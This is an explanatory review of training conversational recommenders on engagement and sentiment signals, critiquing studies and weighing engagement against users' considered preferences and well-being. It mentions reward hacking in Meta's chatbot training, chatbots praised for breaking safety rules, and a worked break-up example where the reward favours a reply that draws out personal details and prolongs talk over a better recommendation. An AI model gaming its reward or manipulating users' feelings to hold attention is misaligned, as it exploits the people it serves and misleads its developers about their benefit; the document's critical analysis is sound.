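# Privacy and manipulation risks of training conversational recommenders on engagement and sentiment

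## How a conversational recommender learns from engagement and sentiment

A conversational recommender suggests items such as films, songs, clothes, restaurants or recipes through dialogue. It lets the user describe what they want, turn a suggestion down and ask for another, whereas the recommender behind a streaming service's home page chooses suggestions without dialogue, based on what the person has watched before. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (2020) defines a conversational recommender as software that helps users with "recommendation-related goals through a multi-turn dialogue", which excludes chatbots that don't make recommendations and systems that answer a single request and stop.

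Early systems followed hand-written dialogue rules and used a conventional recommender to choose items. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Mahmud, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text, then made open-ended conversation possible. Companies now run conversational recommenders in shopping, media, travel and health.

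In a typical exchange, a user writes that she loved *Arrival* and wants something like it for tonight. The system suggests *Contact*. She replies, "Seen it. Anything less heavy?" The system offers *The Martian* and mentions its humour, and she answers, "Oh nice, that sounds fun!"

The user gave no explicit feedback, which is a judgement that a user makes on purpose, such as pressing a thumbs-up button under a reply. She did give implicit signals, which are behaviour that a developer reads as feedback though the user did not offer it as such. She spent some seconds on each reply and kept talking, and her tone went from flat to pleased.

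Most of these signals measure engagement, which is how much people use a system, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. *SkillChain* (2026), on a shopping assistant that works from images, lists how many users click a product card or ask a follow-up question, how often they scroll to the end of a reply, how many seconds they stay on it, and whether they come back within the week. Another signal, the sentiment shift, is the change in the emotional tone of a user's messages from before a recommendation to after it. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as positive and negative, scores the tone.

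The developer presumably cares whether the user got a good recommendation. Reading time and mood are measurable proxies for that.

### Why developers want implicit signals

Very few users rate replies. The usual figure is 1–3% of users, but the evidence for it is thin. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a study of mouse movements and gaze as feedback, takes the figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which states it in the introduction without having measured it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a count from a live product, in which about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a Love reaction, a heart that users can add by pressing on a reply. The paper calls this an implicit signal, but it is explicit feedback on the definition above because pressing a heart is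 a deliberate judgement. The two figures are not comparable, since one counts users and the other counts messages, but on either one a developer would need a long time to collect many ratings.

The few people who do rate are also a skewed sample. Wang and colleagues note that they tend to give strong praise or strong complaints. Asking everyone for ratings more often may lower satisfaction, according to earlier work that Chang and colleagues cite.

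Every user provides behavioural data without extra effort, since anyone who opens a reply spends some time on it. Many people also react in words. In the 88,920 real ChatGPT conversations that Wang and colleagues used, an automatic grader had found signs of dissatisfaction in about 12% and satisfaction in about 5%. In much of this feedback, people are correcting the system. A message like "no, I meant the older one" is a borderline case, because the user only wants to clear up a misunderstanding but the developer treats it as a rating.

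Search engines and older recommenders learned from this kind of data, mostly clicks. A chat often contains nothing to click, as Chang and colleagues observe, and this pushes developers to use reading time, scrolling and tone instead.

A newer motive for training on behaviour data is that developers of language models worry about running out of public text, while behaviour records keep growing. The AllSpark Team's *Vela* (2026) makes that case and tests it. The team took the histories of 100,000 users of a social media platform (what they viewed, searched for, bought, posted, followed and hid), showed a model the earlier part of each history, and gave it questions about the user, many of them about what that person did next. After training on about 75,000 of these tasks, the model scored 11.5 points higher on held-out tasks of the same kind, and 4 points higher on average on general tests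 in areas such as science and mathematics. If that result holds up, demand for behaviour data will spread beyond recommendation.

### The training pipeline, step by step

Reinforcement learning uses such signals to train a recommender to score better, by making it more likely to produce outputs that earned a high score. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains how the terms of reinforcement learning apply to recommendation. The state is what the system knows about the user, the action is the item it recommends, the policy is the rule that picks an action in a given state, and the reward is typically the user's clicks. In a conversation, the state becomes the dialogue so far and the action becomes the next reply.

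*RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback in Conversational Recommenders* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this directly to engagement and sentiment. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method in which people compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Yang and colleagues replace people's judgements with implicit signals, using a three-stage pipeline.

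In supervised training, the first stage, the language model learns to predict the next utterance in recorded recommendation dialogues. By imitating them, it picks up how a recommender talks and which films come up in which contexts, but it gets no information about whether a suggestion pleased anybody.

Next comes the reward model, a model that learns to score replies. It takes the dialogue so far and a candidate reply, and returns a single number. Yang and colleagues build the score from three ingredients:

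- Engagement, for which scroll depth or time spent on an item stands in.
- Sentiment shift, which a classifier computes from the user's tone before and after the recommendation.
- Relevance, the similarity between the user's request and the suggested item. The system turns each into a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so that a value near 1 means a close match.

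Engagement measures and classifier outputs serve as the labels in place of human annotation, a practice that machine-learning researchers call weak supervision. A developer needs a reward model to estimate the scores of new replies the recommender will write, because a log of past signals covers only replies that users have already seen.

A recommender can also use tone without a reward model. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a much lighter scheme that computes a reward between −1 and 1 directly from the user's next message, based on sentiment keywords and whether the topic stays coherent. The scheme uses this reward to adjust a stored representation of the user and does not change the language model.

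In the last stage of Yang and colleagues' pipeline the recommender writes replies, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the recommender. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that improves a model in small steps. Its objective is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\,A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

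Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives the reply at turn $t$, given the dialogue so far, is $p_{\text{new}}$, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the same probability before the update. Their ratio, $\rho_t$, is 1 when the probability hasn't changed and 1.1 when the reply has become ten per cent more likely. The advantage, $A_t$, measures how much better the reply did than the model was expected to do from that point in the dialogue, and is negative if the reply did worse. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, the minimum picks the smaller of the two products, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the turns in the batch.

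Yang and colleagues' experiment used $\epsilon = 0.2$. If the old model gave a reply with probability 0.10 and the reply's advantage is positive, the objective grows as the probability rises to 0.12, and raising it further in that round adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, the objective grows as the probability falls, but only until it reaches 0.08. The minimum matters when an update makes a bad reply more likely, because the penalty then applies in full.

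Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the clipping in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* because unrestrained updates can wreck a model. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without restraint averaged −0.39. Clipping limits how far the model moves in each round, but the changes can still add up because each round starts where the last one ended. Han and colleagues add a separate penalty for drifting from the original model, while Yang and colleagues describe no such penalty.

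Training aims to maximize the expected reward over the whole conversation, so the credit for a reply also includes rewards from later turns.

### What the experiment found

Yang and colleagues tried this with two public sets of dialogues and a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the model in *Vela*.

Li, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2018, *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations*) collected the first dataset, ReDial, which holds over 10,000 conversations about films. Paid workers talked in pairs, one seeking a film and the other recommending, and the seeker filled in a form on whether they had seen and liked each film mentioned (Kostric and Balog, 2026, *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset*). The second dataset, OpenDialKG, has 12,000 recommendation dialogues about films and books, according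 to *Towards Conversational Recommendation over Multi-Type Dialogs* (2020).

Yang and colleagues emulated the reading times for these conversations because they had no real ones. They also had no users for the reinforcement learning stage, so the model talked to a simulated user, a program that follows behavioural rules, in batches of 128 conversations.

Their main measure is the hit rate at 5, the percentage of cases in which the right item is among the model's top five suggestions. On ReDial it rose from 42.3 after supervised training to 56.0 after reinforcement learning, and on OpenDialKG from 38.6 to 53.4. They also ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, by training with one ingredient of the reward at a time. The results on ReDial:

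| Reward during training | Hit rate at 5 | NDCG at 5 | BLEU-4 | "Satisfaction gain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 42.3 | 34.1 | 21.5 | 0% |
| Engagement only | 48.2 | 38.6 | 24.1 | +10.4% |
| Sentiment shift only | 46.9 | 36.8 | 23.5 | +9.2% |
| Relevance only | 44.5 | 34.3 | 22.9 | +8.1% |
| All three | 56.0 | 47.8 | 26.3 | +17.1% |

NDCG is higher when the right item ranks closer to the top of the list, and BLEU-4 measures how much the system's wording overlaps with a human reference reply.

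In the ablation, relevance used alone improves the hit rate least, by 2.2 points compared with 5.9 for engagement, even though it is the only ingredient that compares the item with the request. This may be because the rules for emulating reading time already assign longer times to items that fit the request, in which case "engagement" here partly measures relevance. Real reading time might not follow that pattern.

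The satisfaction gain in the last column deserves the most suspicion. Yang and colleagues compute it as a weighted average of the gains in engagement and sentiment, the two quantities they had trained the model to raise. It therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but it cannot show that anyone would be more satisfied, and no real users took part in the study.

The hit rates are also hard to compare with other published results. Kostric and Balog re-ran seven well-known systems on ReDial, and the best found about 28% of the right films with ten suggestions and about 52% with fifty. Yang and colleagues report a hit rate of 56% with only five suggestions, and 42.3% for their supervised baseline. The measures differ a little, since a hit needs only one right film, while Kostric and Balog count the share of right films found. Yang and colleagues also do not state how many films their model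 chose among, and a short candidate list would explain much of the gap. Repeating films also scores well on ReDial. Kostric and Balog found that a trivial program that repeats films already named in the conversation gets 4.3% of first suggestions right, compared with 4.9% for the best of the trained systems. A higher hit rate on this dataset therefore does not necessarily mean better recommendations.

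The paper also shows smaller signs of haste. The text gives an average hit-rate gain of 13.5 points, but the figures in its table average 14.25. In the introduction, Yang and colleagues announce comparisons with other recommenders and with GPT-4 and Claude, but the results table contains only the supervised GPT-2. They acknowledge that simulated feedback may not carry over to real settings and that they have yet to deal with reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task well. The paper illustrates the method clearly but is weak evidence that the method helps anyone.

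### The same recipe with real users

Other developers have tested parts of this method on live products with many more people. An early example is Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on labels taken directly from user behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. The chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30%. The chatbot's own weights never changed, so this was not yet reinforcement learning.

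Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot using a reward model that predicts Love reactions. The most strongly trained version received 28% more of them in a live test, but the training also led to some reward hacking. They list other signals the same method could use: whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day.

Unlike those two products, the music assistant in ByteDance's Douyin Music app, described in *MuChator* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a recommender. A user can type that she just got promoted and wants songs for it. Its training follows the same stages as theirs, on a larger scale. The model first learns about music and about listeners, including their age, gender, occupation and whether they liked or skipped each track. It then learns from example requests and playlists. Reinforcement learning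 comes last, with a reward based on how well the songs fit the request and the listener's tastes, and on some basic rules. In a live test, the assistant raised the number of days users were active by 46.49%. That figure covers the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much the reward contributed, and active days are themselves a measure of engagement. *WeMusic-Agent* (2025) reports a similar design for WeChat's music service, where the existing ranking model, built on large-scale user behaviour, scores the assistant's suggestions for personal fit.

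Developers can train a conversational recommender on judgments of answer quality instead of raw engagement. According to *E-GenRM* (2026), Taobao's shopping agent, which handles over 100,000 queries a day, was trained using a model that judges the quality of its answers, and users were more satisfied with the result in a 14-day live test.

There is less evidence on sentiment shift. Han and colleagues name it as an option but trained on hearts, and a program generated the mood changes in Yang and colleagues' experiment. User research adds little. Mahmud and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of how people experience conversational recommenders. Eighteen of them measured satisfaction, but mostly with questionnaires afterward, and they rarely tracked how people felt from one turn to the next.

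### A film after a break-up

To see what such a reward favours, suppose a developer gives engagement a weight of 0.5, sentiment shift 0.3 and relevance 0.2, with each scored from 0 to 1. A user writes that her boyfriend has just left her and asks for a film to watch tonight.

Reply A suggests *Forgetting Sarah Marshall*, a comedy about getting over an ex that fits her request well, and wishes her a good evening. She reads the reply quickly, says thanks and leaves to watch the film. Reply B offers sympathy, asks how long the relationship lasted and what happened, and near the end mentions a film that has little to do with what she wanted. She stays, writes several long messages, and sounds better by the end.

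| | Engagement (0.5) | Sentiment shift (0.3) | Relevance (0.2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.39 |
| Reply B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.71 |

B scores much higher than A, although it is the worse recommendation. A modest change in the weights would not reverse this. If engagement and sentiment stay at a ratio of five to three, A scores higher only when relevance has more than about 51% of the total weight.

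If PPO trains the model on these scores and the model initially gives A and B equally often, the average reward is 0.55, so B has an advantage of +0.16 and A of −0.16. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the first round of training rewards raising B's share from 50% only up to 60%. If every round reaches its limit, B's share rises to 72% after the second round and about 86% after the third. This calculation covers only one turn, and B can also earn reward in later turns because it leads to a longer conversation, while A ends it.

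B may have been a good reply, since some people who ask for a film after a break-up do want to talk, and a friend might well have answered the same way. But the reward is the same whether the talk comforted her or merely kept her from her film.

This kind of training raises three concerns. The signals, and the personal details that a reply like B draws out, can reveal things about a person that she never meant to disclose. Training on this data may produce a system that manipulates her feelings and takes up her time instead of helping her choose. And someone who doesn't know that her pauses and moods serve as feedback can hardly have agreed to it.

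## Whether engagement and sentiment show what users want

Whether the reward was wrong to favour the long talk after the break-up depends on what the recommender is supposed to serve. A developer could aim at any of five things:

- Engagement is how much the user uses the system.
- Momentary mood is how the user feels during the conversation, which the sentiment shift tries to track.
- Stated satisfaction is the verdict a user gives when somebody asks, for example in a star rating.
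- Reflective preferences are what the user would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts in hand.
- Well-being is how well the person's life goes over the longer run. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on language models that give personal advice, define it as the extent to which an interaction supports someone's longer-term functioning, as opposed to improving how they feel right now.

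Much of the time the five agree. Someone who gets a film she loves will probably enjoy the chat, rate it well, be glad of it the next day and come back. But any two of them can come apart:

| Pair | A case where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Engagement and mood | A recommender keeps suggesting films the user has seen. She sends eight messages to correct it and gets more irritated with each. |
| Engagement and stated satisfaction | The first suggestion is exactly right. The user leaves after twenty seconds and would give it five stars. |
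| Engagement and reflective preference | A man who meant to be asleep by eleven is still asking about thrillers at one. |
| Engagement and well-being | A woman in debt chats with a shopping assistant every evening and usually buys something. |
| Mood and stated satisfaction | A user asks for a documentary about a famine. It leaves her miserable and she rates it five stars. |
| Mood and reflective preference | "That jacket is perfect for your interview" cheers a user up. He would rather have heard that it's too casual. |
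| Mood and well-being | Someone who wants to get fit enjoys the easy workouts an assistant suggests, and would gain more from ones that hurt. |
| Stated satisfaction and reflective preference | A user rates a laptop suggestion highly, unaware that a cheaper model has the same parts. |
| Stated satisfaction and well-being | A gambler gives top marks to the betting app that is emptying his savings account. |
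| Reflective preference and well-being | A man with heart disease has weighed his doctor's advice and still asks for recipes with plenty of butter. |

### The argument for implicit signals

Nobody can train a recommender on "make users happy" directly. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) makes this point about social media: a goal as broad as keeping people entertained is no use for deciding which post to show a particular user next. Developers need something they can measure for every decision, and the case for using behaviour rests on three premises:

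1. What people do reveals what they prefer.
2. The signals measure that behaviour accurately.
3. Giving people what their behaviour shows they prefer benefits them.

If all three hold, training on the signals benefits users. This argument has a precedent in economics. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists usually trust what people choose over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what the respondent thinks the researcher wants to hear. For example, many people fill a watchlist with serious documentaries but spend their evenings watching sitcoms, so a recommender that relied on the watchlist would serve them badly.

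### How accurate the signals are

A log showing that a reply stayed on screen for forty seconds doesn't show whether the user read it, walked away or got stuck on a confusing sentence. Tone can also mislead. A classifier may score a sarcastic "Great, another superhero film" as delight, and a user who arrives upset will often sound calmer ten minutes later whatever the recommender suggested. PPO compares each reply's reward with the expected reward, so it can correct for some of this calming over time, but not for a classifier that misses sarcasm.

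Chang and colleagues tested mouse and gaze signals with a dataset called IFLLM. They hired 59 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. In each of 1,336 tasks, a worker picked a topic, spent at least 90 seconds asking a chatbot at least three questions about it, and judged the answers. In 695 of these, two models answered side by side and the worker chose between them. About ten times a second, the researchers recorded the mouse's position and, through the webcam, roughly where the worker was looking.

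Mouse activity tracked eye movements well on long answers, because people had to scroll, but the two were only weakly correlated on short ones. Some workers read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the answer. Workers also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. Ten seconds on a reply therefore means different things for different people and page layouts.

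The signals still helped predict which answer a worker preferred. Reward models that had only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% with mouse and gaze features added, such as how far into each answer the worker got. That figure is slightly inflated because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they then tested on. Without that selection, the accuracy was 61%.

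They went on to train eight small language models on the predicted preferences, using direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer of a pair and less likely to write the other. GPT-4.1 mini then scored the models' answers from 1 to 10, before and after this training:

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy at predicting workers' choices | Gain in score |
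|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' actual choices | 100%, by definition | 0.11 |

The near-tripling that Chang and colleagues report, from 0.12 to 0.35, comes from the version without gaze, although the version with both mouse and gaze data predicted preferences slightly better. Training on the workers' actual choices helped less than training on predictions of those choices. This may be an artefact of the method, because the predictions came with confidence levels, which let the training rely more on the clearest cases, while the actual choices had none. So the experiment doesn't show that observing people works better than asking them. In a small check on 30 prompts and one model, human judges preferred the mouse-and-gaze version to the text-only one, but they agreed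 with each other only weakly.

The workers also reported their satisfaction just after reading. At best, IFLLM shows that behaviour predicts stated satisfaction somewhat better than chance among people the researchers paid to read and required to stay for a minute and a half.

Implicit signals that are only 61% or 64% accurate could still be useful if their errors were random, because a company with millions of users could average them out. But there is evidence that some of the errors are biased in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that bias.

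#### Praise and complaints

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies what people write back to chatbots, using two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats, and LMSYS comes from a site where visitors compare chatbots. The paper counts praise as positive feedback and treats rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, correcting it or asking for missing information as negative.

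In 109 hand-labelled conversations, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. GPT-4o mini detected only about 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. On LMSYS, many of them were attempts to get a chatbot to break its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. On WildChat, the requests that led to praise were, on average, the best written. Praise is therefore an unreliable guide, because it can follow a good answer in one group of users and a harmful one in another. A shopping assistant would face this problem if a customer thanked it for finding dangerous diet pills.

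Liu and colleagues then tried to train two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on this feedback. One method simply made praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. In the others, a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, wrote new replies for the two models to imitate, sometimes with the user's complaint in view. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-turn questions, and WildBench has longer and harder ones that real users asked. These are the scores after training on WildChat, where higher is better:

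| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised replies up, criticised replies down | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

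Using the content of complaints gave the best results on the short questions. On the hard ones, it did much worse than ignoring the feedback and copying the stronger model's replies to random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. If that is right, complaints should help a recommender more with vague requests like "something fun for tonight" than with precise ones like "a French thriller from the 1970s under two hours".

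#### What silence means

Most users neither praise nor complain. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two difficulties with learning from actions such as copying a reply. First, inaction isn't a definite negative, because someone who doesn't copy a reply may still have liked it. Second, some replies prompt action far more than others, which creates selection bias. People often copy a useful fact into a document, but they rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoyed it.

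Their method, ImplicitRM, treats an observed action as the product of two hidden facts:

$$Y = Y^{*}\times T$$

For a film recommender, $Y$ could be 1 if the user saves the film to her watchlist and 0 if not. $Y^{*}$ is 1 if she likes the suggestion, and $T$ is 1 if she is in a situation where she would act on liking it. There are four combinations, and only one of them (she likes it and acts) leads to a save. The other three look identical in the data. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that she likes the suggestion and $t$ the estimated probability that she would act. If she didn't save the film, the probability that she liked it anyway is

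$$\frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.6. If the user rarely saves anything and $t$ is 0.2, the formula gives 0.48/0.88, or about 55%, so not saving a film is only weak evidence that she dislikes it. If she saves nearly everything she likes and $t$ is 0.9, it gives 0.06/0.46, or about 13%. ImplicitRM trains the reward model on these percentages instead of counting every unsaved film as a failure, then re-estimates $p$ and $t$ and repeats.

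Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three collections of rated replies, hiding ratings to imitate implicit feedback. On UltraFeedback, one of the three, ImplicitRM explained 52% of the variation in the true preferences, compared with 48% for the best rival method and 15% for a reward model that treated silence as dislike. ImplicitRM's advantage over that model was largest when few satisfied users acted, as is usual in a live product.

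They also prove that the correction is unbiased, but only if the estimated probabilities of the four combinations are right. This is a strong assumption because saves alone determine only the product of $p$ and $t$. A save rate of 12% could mean that 60% of people like a film and 20% of those save it, or that 20% like it and 60% of those save it. Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the saves, and a simulation can't show whether real data contains it.

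ImplicitRM also assumes that an action always means approval, but the praise in the LMSYS chats casts doubt on this. Reading time and tone fit the method even less well, since a long pause may mean interest or confusion.

### Whether behaviour reveals preference

Even perfect measurements might not show what users want, because people may do things they would not choose on reflection. Milli and colleagues looked for this gap between behavior and preference on Twitter, whose main feed ranked posts by how likely the user was to reply, repost, linger and so on.

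In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each: the top ten from the engagement-ranked feed, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order. For each they reported how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium:

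| Outcome | Engagement-ranked feed compared with the chronological one |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the engagement-ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. But users wanted its posts only marginally more than the most recent ones, and they wanted its political posts less. The small preference for its posts overall suggests that engagement carries some information about what people want, though not much for a system with so much data.

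Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see, out of that person's roughly twenty. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked feed, more happiness, and less hostility between political camps. But hostility fell almost entirely because the feed dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. On reflection, people may want to hear mostly from those who agree with them.

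The third feed had only about twenty posts to draw on, half of which an engagement algorithm had picked. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit measured reactions to single posts, so it can't show lasting effects.

A newer study points to the same conclusion. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about values such as tradition and caring for others, and compared their answers with the values in their feeds. People's own values correlated positively (0.30) with those in posts from accounts they followed, and negatively (−0.15) with those in posts the algorithm promoted. The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation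 for Republicans was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, probably because people reply to posts that annoy them. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The engagement figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people, and nobody has yet tested experimentally whether angry replies cause the mismatch.

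Film recommendations seldom make people as angry as politics does, so these results don't carry over directly. The finding on replies is still a concern for conversational recommenders, because almost everything a user does in a chat is a reply. The message count goes up whether the user writes "No, not another war film" or "tell me more".

### Whether following behaviour benefits people

The Chai experiment, in which a reward model chose among a chatbot's draft replies, is an early demonstration that optimising for engagement produces engagement. Irvine and colleagues compared three versions of the reward model over thirty days, each trained to predict a different behaviour:

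| Behaviour the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Even two measures of engagement conflicted here, as the version that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back. A developer who maximises session length may be giving up return visits, which companies usually care about more. Engagement also depends on things other than what a reply says. In another test, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

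Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and return, so they counted longer chats and more returns as success. They did not measure whether users felt better, were glad afterwards of the time they had spent, or would otherwise have done something else with it. Their closest measure of dissatisfaction was how often people asked for a different reply, which fell by about 8%. Chat length and return visits may be a reasonable starting point for an app that sells entertaining conversation. With a film recommender, a long conversation is more often a drawback, since the user came for a film.

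People can also keep using something they wish they didn't need. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used interviews, diaries and group discussions to study 18 Americans who turned to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Many had lost access to therapy or could not afford it. They valued immediate, nonjudgmental responses. They also worried about dependence and one-sided validation, but often kept using the chatbots anyway. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through."

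Her usage log would look like an enthusiast's. Her choosing a chatbot shows that she prefers it to her alternatives, but she may have none. The chatbot may still be good for her, and taking it away could make things worse. The study had 18 participants, all of whom already used chatbots this way, so it can't show how common her situation is. It does show why return visits are poor evidence of benefit when people have few other options.

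A better mood doesn't reliably show that a user has benefited, either. Anderson and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people get used to pleasant changes, so a series of small improvements in mood may not make their lives better. They give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant about a love interest's ambiguous messages. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer each time, and a reward based on the user's next message would favour it, but over several weeks it can keep the person from accepting that the love interest probably isn't interested.

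### What else a developer could train on

The simplest alternative is to ask users what they want, as social media platforms already do with short surveys and "show less" buttons. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, so it needn't hurt the platform's business.

But answers are scarce, and some carry little information. On Chai, 84% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum. Training a reward model to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Conversation length was the wrong test for ratings, so this result doesn't prove them useless. Still, a scale on which most ratings are the maximum can't separate good replies from excellent ones. Platforms funded by advertising also have a reason to avoid any training target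 that might reduce the time users spend on them.

A developer who has only a few answers from users can use behaviour to predict the rest. The IFLLM reward model, for example, uses mouse movements to predict the preference that a worker stated. Yang and colleagues' film recommender, by contrast, treats engagement itself as the target. The difference matters when engagement and stated preferences conflict. If people linger on confusing replies and then rate them badly, a model that predicts ratings can learn that lingering on such replies is a bad sign, whereas a model that rewards lingering will produce more confusing replies. Predicting ratings costs more than using raw engagement, since the developer has to keep collecting fresh ratings as the recommender changes. It also doesn't improve privacy, because the company still records all the behaviour.

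Asking users later gets closer to what they prefer on reflection. A recommender could ask the next day whether the user watched the film and was glad she did. But fewer people will answer, and their answers arrive too late to guide the conversation they are about. It is also hard to tell which of the recommender's replies an answer reflects. If a user has twelve conversations in a month, with six replies in each, and then reports that she is fairly satisfied, that one answer has to be spread over 72 replies. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and Anderson and colleagues argue that it pushes developers back towards whatever they can measure after each reply.

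Well-being is harder still. Psychologists have tested questionnaires for it, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, but a film recommender has very little influence on people's life satisfaction. If a better recommender raised it by 0.02 standard deviations, which seems generous, a developer would need about 40,000 people in each group to detect the difference, by the usual rule of thumb (16 divided by the square of the effect). A large platform could run that test once or twice a year to compare two versions of its system, but it could not use the result to score individual replies.

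Anderson and colleagues suggest some ways to measure how conversations affect users. The easiest is to score replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether a reply keeps emotional support separate from agreement. Someone would still have to check that those features predict better outcomes. A harder option is to train a model to predict, from the first part of a conversation, how it will turn out for the user. The hardest is to follow up with users and train on which conversations they came to regret. All of these require users to opt in, and the follow-ups would collect more intimate data than a watch history. Anderson and colleagues accept that such measurement is noisy and sensitive, but reply that companies already shape people's lives by training on engagement without checking the results.

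Another objection is that a developer who defines users' well-being is being paternalistic. For example, a man with heart disease may know the risks of butter and still decide he wants it in his recipes. The assistant treats him like a child if it keeps steering him towards steamed fish because its developer has a view about how long people ought to live.

Anderson and colleagues reply that well-being should be a mode users choose. A user could ask the assistant to carry out requests, to think a problem through with them or to challenge them. When the assistant pushed back, it would give a short reason tied to the user's goals, and the user could overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

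This answers the objection fairly well for the man with the recipes, who can leave the mode off. Training on engagement isn't neutral either, because a developer who trains on time spent has also decided which of the user's wishes count, and has chosen the ones that suit the company. Paternalism is at least meant to do the user good. The objection does rule out applying a single standard of well-being to everybody without asking.

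For most recommendations, a more modest target might be enough. The system could ask the user what she wants from it, such as "help me pick something in five minutes" or "get me to watch fewer crime dramas", and the developer could measure success against her answer. That answer may be as aspirational as the watchlist of documentaries, though, so the system would have to let her change it and occasionally ask whether it is still what she wants.

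## What the signals let a system infer about a person

A recommender that asks people what they want can also infer a good deal that they never told it. These facts or guesses are called inferred data. A profile is the stored collection of one user's stated and inferred data.

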